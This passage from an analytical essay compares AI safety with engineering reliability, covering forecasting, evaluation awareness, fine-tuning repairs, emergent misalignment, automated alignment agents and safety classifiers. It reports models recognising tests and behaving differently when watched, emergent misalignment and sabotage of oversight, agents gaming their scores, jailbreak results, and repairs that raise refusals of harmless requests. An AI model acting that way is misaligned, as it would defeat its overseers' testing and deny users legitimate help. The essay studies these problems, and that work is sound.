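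Who is right matters less for safety than one might expect, because the victim of a 50-step cyberattack cares whether the whole attack succeeds, and that success rate still jumps. Schaeffer's explanation does suggest that we could get some warning by measuring smaller models on single steps, or by detecting successes too rare for an ordinary test to pick up. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes PassUntil, a measure designed to detect very small improvements in this way, which its inventors used to predict the performance of larger models from smaller ones. The survey also reports evidence that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable.

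Such predictions often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes as loss falls. They found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Loss can fall smoothly even when task results are irregular. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. So a developer might predict the next model's loss accurately and still not know which abilities come with it, because no earlier model has reached that loss. Even with a good forecasting method, somebody has to think of the dangerous ability and write a test for it.

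### Forecasting particular behaviours

Developers want to know what a model will tend to do as well as what it can do. Researchers have recently tried to forecast these tendencies from training data, small sets of tests and old conversations.

Even experts can misjudge how training data will affect a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, the dataset turned out to have made it more dishonest. Only a few dozen such cases were known, so the researchers wrote programs to search for more. In one method, a language model writes a fine-tuning dataset of about 150 examples. The program trains a small model on it and checks for an unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. It keeps the datasets that produce the behaviour,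 look ordinary and have effects that other language models cannot easily guess from the data, then varies them and repeats the process. Together, the methods produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours.

The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to people who work in machine learning and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the most capable language models scored 86% on the same datasets, although bigger models were not reliably better. The search had favoured surprising datasets, so people would probably do better on typical ones. But a developer looking at new data gets no list of possible side effects to choose from.

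*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes using features of the model's internal response to the training data to predict unintended behaviours before any fine-tuning. The method showed promise on two families of open models, but it needs access to the model's internal activity and does not identify which training examples cause the behaviours. Both this method and the one by Ye and colleagues concern fine-tuning, so they start from an existing model and could not have predicted how it would turn out before its pretraining began.

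Other forecasts are made after training but before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in ten thousand attempts, and some wordings of the request succeed more often than others. For each wording, they measured *p*, the probability that the model would show the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* does. Among the most successful wordings, the score needed to be in the top 1/*n* rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They therefore fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the worst case among many more requests.

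They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, though mostly for tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers drew both the small test and the large one from the same source, so they did not test the method on new kinds of request, such as those from real attackers who change their methods when the old ones fail.

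In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where possible, they compared this method with an existing set of difficult test prompts. In the 13 comparable cases where the frequency of misbehaviour actually changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction of change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

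Their estimates of how often each misbehaviour would happen were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between their simulation and the real service, which they might be able to remove. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better where rates changed a lot.

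These forecasts are useful, and similar ones may well improve. But Williams and colleagues studied successive models in a single series, and warn against assuming the method would still work if models' abilities changed suddenly. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The forecasts therefore work best for common misbehaviour in a model much like the last one. They work less well for rare failures in models unlike any before, which are what the people most worried about advanced AI fear.

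### Whether building has to come first

Some people argue that because developers can't predict a new model's behaviour, they must build it to find out. They point out that aeroplanes flew for decades before engineers could compute the flow of air around a whole aircraft. If governments had required a theory of that flow first, nobody would have flown, and engineers might never have developed the theory, since much of the demand for it came from aviation. Powerful AI may likewise fail in ways that no current theory would predict. On this view, developers should build it, take precautions to limit the damage, and learn from what goes wrong.

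This objection is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete theory before the first experiment. But the aviation pioneers could measure what they could not calculate, and the Wrights learned a good deal about wings in a wind tunnel before they flew. AI developers can likewise train small models to learn about a larger one before training it. This works well for predicting loss, but it may not work for predicting a dangerous ability, because a small model that never finishes a 50-step task gets the same score whether the ability is about to appear or is a long way off.

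The argument also fails to distinguish building a model from using it. A manufacturer has to build a prototype to test it in flight, but it doesn't have to carry passengers on the test flights. The aviation example therefore supports building a model to study it, with effective precautions, much better than it supports releasing one. The argument also assumes that developers can find out how a model behaves once they have built it. For aircraft, this was broadly true of the airframe but much less true of the software that manufacturers later added.

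### What a clean test record proves

The calculation for Worden's imaginary multiplier applies to any tested system. After *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 appears because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and *e*^(−3) is about 5%.) After 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses.

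The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. Setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes three million tests without a failure. A developer can run these far more cheaply than an aircraft maker can fly three million flights, which is an advantage for AI. But Jones and colleagues note that language models already answer billions of requests a day, and at a billion a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily.

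Stricter standards, such as those in aviation, are hard to reach this way. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They estimate that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single copy and more than three centuries for a thousand copies running in parallel.

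Finding and repairing faults during testing does not avoid the problem. The table shows some figures from tests of a military-style command and control program whose programmers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Times are in the original units.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
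| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the program's total running time grew almost twelvefold, but its reliability grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers fix them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a better statistical model would not help, because the failures do not contain enough information.

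A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly one worse than the fault it fixed. On this view, testing can give confidence in a repair only if the program then runs for a long time without a failure. This is a serious problem for developers who retrain a model whenever it fails a test, since the earlier clean results came from a model with different weights.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as knowledge of a system's structure and records of good engineering practice. They concluded that this evidence helped but that nobody had a way to demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements for such reliability had prompted the original paper.

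Regulators approved such software anyway. The Airbus A320 depended on computers to fly, and *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the plane, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the plane's software. So aerospace practice has sometimes fallen short of the standard that critics of AI attribute to it. However, the paper recommends a kind of safety by design, in which engineers choose a structure they will be able to validate and avoid one whose reliability depends on quantities they can't accurately measure.

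### Models that can tell a test from real use

The 3/*n* rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet and the system behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Engineers can rely on the second condition for most machines, since a boiler's strength, for example, does not depend on whether an inspector is present. But in 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to do so.

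This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it can increase without anyone intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This part used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The researchers also found that such reasoning affected how often the model misbehaved.

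Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed this up in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which defines metagaming as reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model when this is not part of its task. On an impossible programming task, the model metagamed in 62.1% of samples late in capability training and in 58.3% after safety training. On another test, which tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers do not know whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

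Spotting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Metagaming appeared alongside both good and bad behaviour, and a model can guess wrongly about what the testers want. A model might also do something reckless because it believes nothing in the test is real. Either way, the test result is a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere.

Later models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series did best. The scores depend partly on which model wrote the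 real transcripts, which accounted for 11% of the variation in one set of measurements.

The OpenAI team that simulated deployment found an even larger gap. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each traditional test set as tests, compared with only about 5% of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. These figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and it may not consider the question otherwise. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from a set of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

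A model may also register the difference between test prompts and real ones without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could tell the two apart using the model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. The EvalDetectBench paper also cites several experiments in which altering the internal activity connected with evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour on safety tests.

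In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it thought it was being tested. A thousand clean test results would then bound its failure rate only in situations that look like tests, which made up about 5% of real conversations for GPT-5.2. No published measurement shows a model this consistent, but clean results alone could not rule one out.

More realistic tests should help. When OpenAI's researchers used real conversations in their simulation, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the results as tests, almost the same share as for genuine traffic. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem for everyday misbehaviour in chat. Reducing it is harder for a situation that has never occurred, such as a model's first chance to do serious damage, because there are no real examples to copy.

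### Which side the objection helps

If a model's properties are hard to predict before training, designers will struggle to rule out its dangers in advance, which counts against safety by design. But post-hoc safety depends on finding those dangers after training. Sam Bowman's plan to build first and correct later assumes that some known technique could probably reveal serious misalignment in time. People who stress how poorly understood these models are have to explain why a developer who could not foresee a fault would be able to find it.

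They have a partial explanation, since testing a finished model reveals much that nobody could have predicted. Bowman would also use many different auditing methods, including some that examine the model's internals rather than its behavior in tests. Using several methods helps more if they fail independently. If two audits each miss one dangerous fault in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in ten thousand will get past both. The second audit adds little if both tend to miss the same subtle faults.

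A commenter on *AI Is Not Software* suggested an outer program, like the one Worden wants, that would take control from the model when its confidence is low or the situation is unlike its training data. The author agreed that systems engineering applies, provided engineers recognise that models fail in their own ways. For instance, two copies of one model will probably make the same mistake on the same input.

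Some precautions, such as keeping a model away from payment systems, work even if no one can predict how the model will behave. Designers can choose these limits before training, so uncertainty about the model is a reason to rely more on safety by design. Setting such limits is difficult commercially as well as technically, because each one removes something customers might want the model to do.

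Defenders of building first can also reply that most uses need far less reliability than an airliner does. If the worst failure is a rude answer, 3,000 failures in a million may be tolerable, and real use soon provides more evidence than any set of tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model meets the full range of real use, and proposes having reasoning models search real conversations for user responses that suggest something has gone wrong. That is a sensible way to catch calculator hacking, which happened often and did little harm each time. But the developer would learn of a rare and enormously harmful failure only after the harm was done.

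## Whether patching carries over from software to neural networks

Training a known fault out of a neural network involves similar steps to fixing a software bug, but a model developer and a programmer do rather different things at each step. Patching has slowly made old software safer, and people who expect the same for AI assume that the two procedures are much alike.

### Fixing a program and fixing a network

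Suppose a banking program lets a customer transfer a negative sum, which takes money out of somebody else's account. A programmer enters a transfer of minus £50 and confirms that it goes through. She finds that the transfer code never checks the sign, and adds a check. Then she runs the regression tests, which are stored cases that the program used to handle correctly, to see whether she has broken anything. If they pass, the bank installs the new version.

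Suppose a language model says the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked directly, but agrees that it is Sydney if a user insists. A developer who tries to reproduce this error may see it in one conversation but not the next, because the model picks its words partly at random and a slight rewording can change the answer. The developer therefore has to measure the fault as a rate, such as 300 in 1,000 test conversations, and any improvement as a drop in that rate.

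The developer then usually doesn't look for the cause. *AI Is Not Software* points out that the nearest thing a model has to source code is its training data and training algorithm, and developers rarely go back to change those. Instead, they train the finished model further. In this case, they would collect conversations in which a user insists on a mistake, pair each with a better answer, and fine-tune the model on the pairs.

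Fine-tuning moves every weight it is allowed to change a little, in whatever direction most reduces the error on the new examples. If θ is the list of weights, *L*_new is the error on those examples and η is a small step size, each update is

θ → θ − η ∇*L*_new

The same update changes the error on any other task, *L*_other, by approximately

−η (∇*L*_other · ∇*L*_new)

The product in brackets is positive when both tasks change the weights in the same direction, so the other task improves too, and negative when they change them in opposite directions, so the other task gets worse. With billions of weights, the product is often close to zero, which is why a model that learns to resist pressure from users can usually still write Python. But nobody chose which tasks would share weights, so we can't tell in advance where the product is large. In the bank's software, by contrast, the programmer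 can read the code and see that the check on negative transfers doesn't affect how statements are printed.

Model developers also run regression tests, but they have to rely on them more than programmers do. A programmer can argue that a patch left most of her program unchanged, whereas fine-tuning may change any of a model's behaviours, including ones nobody has written a test for.

Networks do well at the last step. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once and restore the old version if something goes wrong, whereas many flaws in ordinary software stay dangerous for years because people don't install the patches. (A developer who has let people download the weights can't recall them.)

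### Whether software faults are as local as they look

In a 2025 essay for readers without technical training, Boyd Kane argued that the software industry had taught the public a lesson that is false for AI: bugs can do great harm, but somebody can always find and fix them. In ordinary software, he says, a skilled person can read the code, find the faulty lines and correct them, and the bug won't come back. A model's faults come mostly from its training data, which is too large for anyone to read. One popular dataset holds about 11 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute some 85,000 years. When developers retrain a model and the bad behaviour stops, they know only that it stopped for the prompts they tried.

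Kane's account of networks is broadly right, but he makes software sound tidier than it is. In 2014 programmers patched a serious flaw in Bash, a program that runs commands on many servers, and within days other people had found ways round the patch. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by triggering a mistake in a program that had been running without trouble. Kane grants in a note that his generalisations fail for programs that run in parallel or interact in complicated ways, which include much of the software people worry about most.

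Software faults are local when designers have worked to keep the parts separate. When they haven't, a patch can have effects far from the lines it changes, much as fine-tuning can change unrelated behavior. Even then, a programmer can read the patch to see what it changes, whereas a fine-tuning update is a long list of small adjustments to numbers, and reading it doesn't explain what it does.

### Corrections that come undone

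Several experiments suggest that safety training can change less than it appears to. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token. On harmful requests, the two differed greatly over the first few tokens of the reply and much less after that. Base models, which had no safety training, also mostly refused when given the opening words of a refusal. Much of what the models learned from safety training seems to have been how to begin a reply, and a model that had started a harmful answer tended to continue it.

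This weakness may come from one way of training rather than from all post-training. When Qi's team added training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the models became more resistant to several kinds of attack. But the problem remained in 2026, when Li and colleagues cited it as a reason to start safety work in pretraining. The ordinary model in their experiments had refused almost every direct harmful request, but fine-tuning on harmful examples easily overcame those refusals.

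Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a theory of why such training is easy to undo. Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, since the better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits anyone needs to store the text. They therefore treat a trained model as a way of compressing several datasets at once in limited space. When further training disturbs the model, they argue, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

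*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| · Δ*D*_KL(*P*_θ ‖ *P*_*D*ᵢ)

|*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ*D*_KL is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. *F* is the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. A large dataset behaves like the stiff spring, and they call the whole effect elasticity.

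If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little further training should damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. This is because a model with limited capacity loses very little overall accuracy when it drops patterns found only in a small dataset.

The formula gives the ratio between two changes but not the size of either, so it explains the effect better than it predicts it. The proof assumes that the frequencies in each dataset follow a particular kind of distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main theoretical limitation. The proof also treats the model as if it had learned all the data together. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and the last dataset strongly influences the model while training on it continues.

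The experiments are more persuasive. In one set, Ji and colleagues split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned base models on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Part of the difference may be only because the earlier copies gave more predictable answers.

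In another set of experiments, they trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (either safe replies or favourable film reviews), and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were returning towards their pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

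If that trend continues, alignment by fine-tuning will get easier to undo as models grow. Ji and colleagues did not track it throughout the training of a large commercial model, which would have been very expensive. Elasticity might also help a developer whose pretraining text was good, because the model would then revert towards acceptable behaviour.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-known case of a side effect from fine-tuning is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed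 in advance. When they trained GPT-4o on the same kind of code but had the user request it for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. So the effect depended on what the code implied about the person supplying it, not just on the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes, which a developer is likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than blatant ones.

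The effect doesn't require examples for the model to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets only a score for each, and they rewarded wrong answers. This model also became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Prior safety training gave some protection in the reinforcement learning experiments but made no real difference when the researchers fine-tuned on written answers.

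To find out what the bad training had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked those that had become more active after the training and adjusted them one at a time. Ten had the strongest control over misalignment, and the most powerful of these responded to what the researchers called a toxic persona. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned versions suppressed them.

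This fits the idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects among them. Fine-tuning on harmful answers would then select a malicious character, which the model plays on every subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. By amplifying single features, they got previously well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Kane is therefore too pessimistic in saying that nobody can trace bad behaviour to its data, although finding a general theme in a million documents is much less precise than finding a faulty line of code.

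A developer trying to fix a model would not deliberately train it on insecure code, so it matters how far the effect extends to ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that when the training data mixed right and wrong answers, the outcome depended on the proportion of wrong ones. Text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This last result is the most worrying for developers because it came from the sort of training companies do.

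The side effects are also uneven and partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning carried some information about how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A developer might use such a measure to decide which old behaviours to retest first.

### Good behaviour spreads too

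Optimists reply that the same mechanism can help. If a few thousand bad examples can change a model's behaviour on every subject, a few good ones might do so too, and a developer would not have to correct each fault separately. Wang and colleagues saw this in their insecure-code model, which stopped giving misaligned answers on their test after further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, a quicker repair than most in a large program. Even examples unrelated to alignment could restore a misaligned model.

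It is less clear whether such a repair removes the fault or covers it up. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones. When he blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow task either. He also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights of models that already had it, but it survived each time. In one case, the model regenerated almost all of the relevant activity in the directions he had cleared.

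Nadaf edited weights directly, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on new examples, so his failures don't refute their success. His failures do show that a fault can persist after a change that directly targets its apparent cause. He studied one model, and his own fine-tunes did not reproduce Betley's contrast. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

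Elasticity is another reason for caution. If 200 examples can restore a model, it may not take many more to make it go wrong again. This is less of a risk if only the developer can fine-tune the model, because the developer then chooses the examples.

### Automated repair of ten known faults

The most extensive evidence that repair works comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents did the repairing. An earlier version had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study came out of Anthropic, as did *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

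Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, invented facts, social bias and revealing private information. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the scores and tried again. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, so they had to get better behaviour out of the small model itself.

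They measured success by the share of the gap that a method closed between the original model's score and a perfect one:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which favors methods that improve the results on every test over methods that do very well on one. For example, if a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is about 32%. If the third figure were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero.

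The researchers screened for side effects by rejecting any method that made the model clearly worse at college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. They then tried the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in audits where another AI system spent several turns trying to provoke bad behaviour.

All ten repairs worked by these measures. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also improved results on the unseen tests, did better than the original model in nearly every audit, and still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, though those researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so expense is a weak argument against this kind of late repair.

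One of the agents' write-ups describes how a fix can change behavior it was meant to leave alone. A small model could correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital but would give a different answer if a user offered it a tip or if its input contained the mistake. Training the model to ignore such added text might also teach it to ignore requests for a particular format, which are added text too. The agent therefore wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, and added others in which the model had to follow harmless formatting instructions. This resembles a programmer making a condition as narrow as possible, but the agent had to test whether the model had learned the intended distinction.

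#### Repairs that pass only their own test

The repairs generalized much less when the agents had only one test to improve on. One team working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, closed 71% of the gap on its test. The team's method closed 2% of the gap on a second test and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 12%. The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams and three tests. Each team improved results on its own test, but on average almost none of the improvement carried over to the others.

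In the banking program, a few test cases are good evidence about all negative transfers, because the programmer knows what the line forbidding them does. But a network can pass a test about prompt injection for reasons that have little to do with prompt injection in general. Using several tests helps, though Chen and colleagues admit that it is hard to know beforehand which ones will lead to a general repair.

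Higher test scores did not always mean safer models, either. The audit rated the original model 7.5 for deception, where lower is safer. The winning repair got 5.7, no better than the 5.4 for a repair from the middle of the agents' ranking. A repair from the bottom got 8.1, although it had slightly improved the test scores. The audit covered only four repairs for each of two faults, so this is weak evidence about how fast the benefit levels off, but it does show that a repair can slightly improve test scores while making the model less safe.

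#### Refusing too much

The most important side effect, refusing harmless requests, appeared when agents worked on ten faults at once in two larger models, of 32 and 72 billion parameters. A model can look safer just by refusing more. The researchers had expected this and rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original did. In the 32-billion run, 69 of the 73 rejections involved this check. The table compares the best version that passed with the highest-scoring version overall, by the share of the gap each closed.

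| Fault | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring version, rejected for refusing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful acts | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |

The rejected version was safer on nine of the ten faults, often by a wide margin. The repairs conflicted with the model's usefulness but not much with one another, since 116 of the 340 scored versions improved on all ten faults. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to accept the weaker repair, and it would be accepting a result like 9.4% for helping with harmful acts.

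#### What the study leaves open

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early copy's score on the same audit the researchers used for the comparison, and the early copy had already had some alignment training.

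They did not test whether any of the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If Ji and colleagues are right, a repair made with 2,400 examples is the kind that later training would undo. Developers could make the repair after all other training, or repeat it after every later stage, but they would have to keep checking that it still works.

All ten faults were well known and had public tests. The agents would have had no score to improve for a fault nobody had thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, argues that automated research could also go wrong where the work is hard to judge, because it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly to avoid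 this problem, but still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was fairly mild, with an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

### Filters that developers can update separately

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier as a filter. The classifier is a second, usually smaller, model that reads the user's request, the reply or both, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. Li and colleagues used one with only 0.6 billion parameters to label their training text.

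A safety classifier is the nearest thing in AI to an ordinary software patch. It has one job, which developers can describe in a sentence and test separately. If people find a way around it, the company can retrain it in days and install it without changing the main model's weights, so the update can't erase anything the main model has learned or alter its personality. A bad update can only make the classifier block too much or too little.

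In early 2025 Anthropic reported on classifiers it had trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless requests, but the new one raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, while increasing computation by about 24%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four people still got past all eight levels, though the company could learn from how they had done it.

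False alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.38% of the rest. In a million requests it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 3,800 harmless ones, so only one blocked request in 41 would be dangerous. The company can accept this if being blocked is a minor nuisance, but it can't treat every alarm as an attack.

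A filter also leaves the main model's dangerous capabilities in place, so anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter. A classifier works best when the harm is visible in the text, as in instructions for a weapon. It works less well when someone splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, or when an agent's harmful action looks like ordinary work. The classifier is also a neural network, so its developers can't inspect its reasoning any better than the main model's.

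### Which conditions for repair a network meets

Engineers have repaired machines successfully when they could see the failures, find a cause, check the repair and survive the losses in the meantime. AI developers can see common faults in everyday use better than most engineers could, because they have records of millions of conversations. They are much less able to see rare faults and behaviour that changes when a model detects a test.

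They can partly meet the second. The toxic persona feature resembles low water in a steamboat's boiler. It occurs alongside the failure, researchers can measure it, and changing it changes the outcome, although nobody can fully explain why. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes signaled misalignment before their ordinary tests detected any. But Nadaf's attempts to edit a similar cause out of a finished model all failed, so finding the cause doesn't yet give developers a dependable way to remove it.

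The comparison with software patching is weakest when it comes to checking the fix. Developers can easily check that a given behaviour has become rarer, and the automated researchers did so hundreds of times for each fault. Developers can check much less reliably that it has become rarer in situations unlike the tests, or that nothing else has changed. More tests and better tools for looking inside the model would help, but neither would give developers the assurance a programmer has that the rest of the program is unchanged.

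Being able to copy a model and restore an old version helps with the last condition as long as the harm stays small. If a repair fails, the developer loses some computing time, whereas the makers of the Comet lost another aircraft and everyone in it. Restoring an old version does not undo harm the model has already done.

Patching therefore carries over best to faults that are frequent, easy to measure and individually minor, and for those faults the objection to the engineering analogy is sound. Even so, these patches need more upkeep than software patches. The check on negative transfers keeps working until somebody edits that part of the program, whereas a developer who trains a model to do anything new has to recheck whether the old patches still work.

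## When trial and error can be relied on

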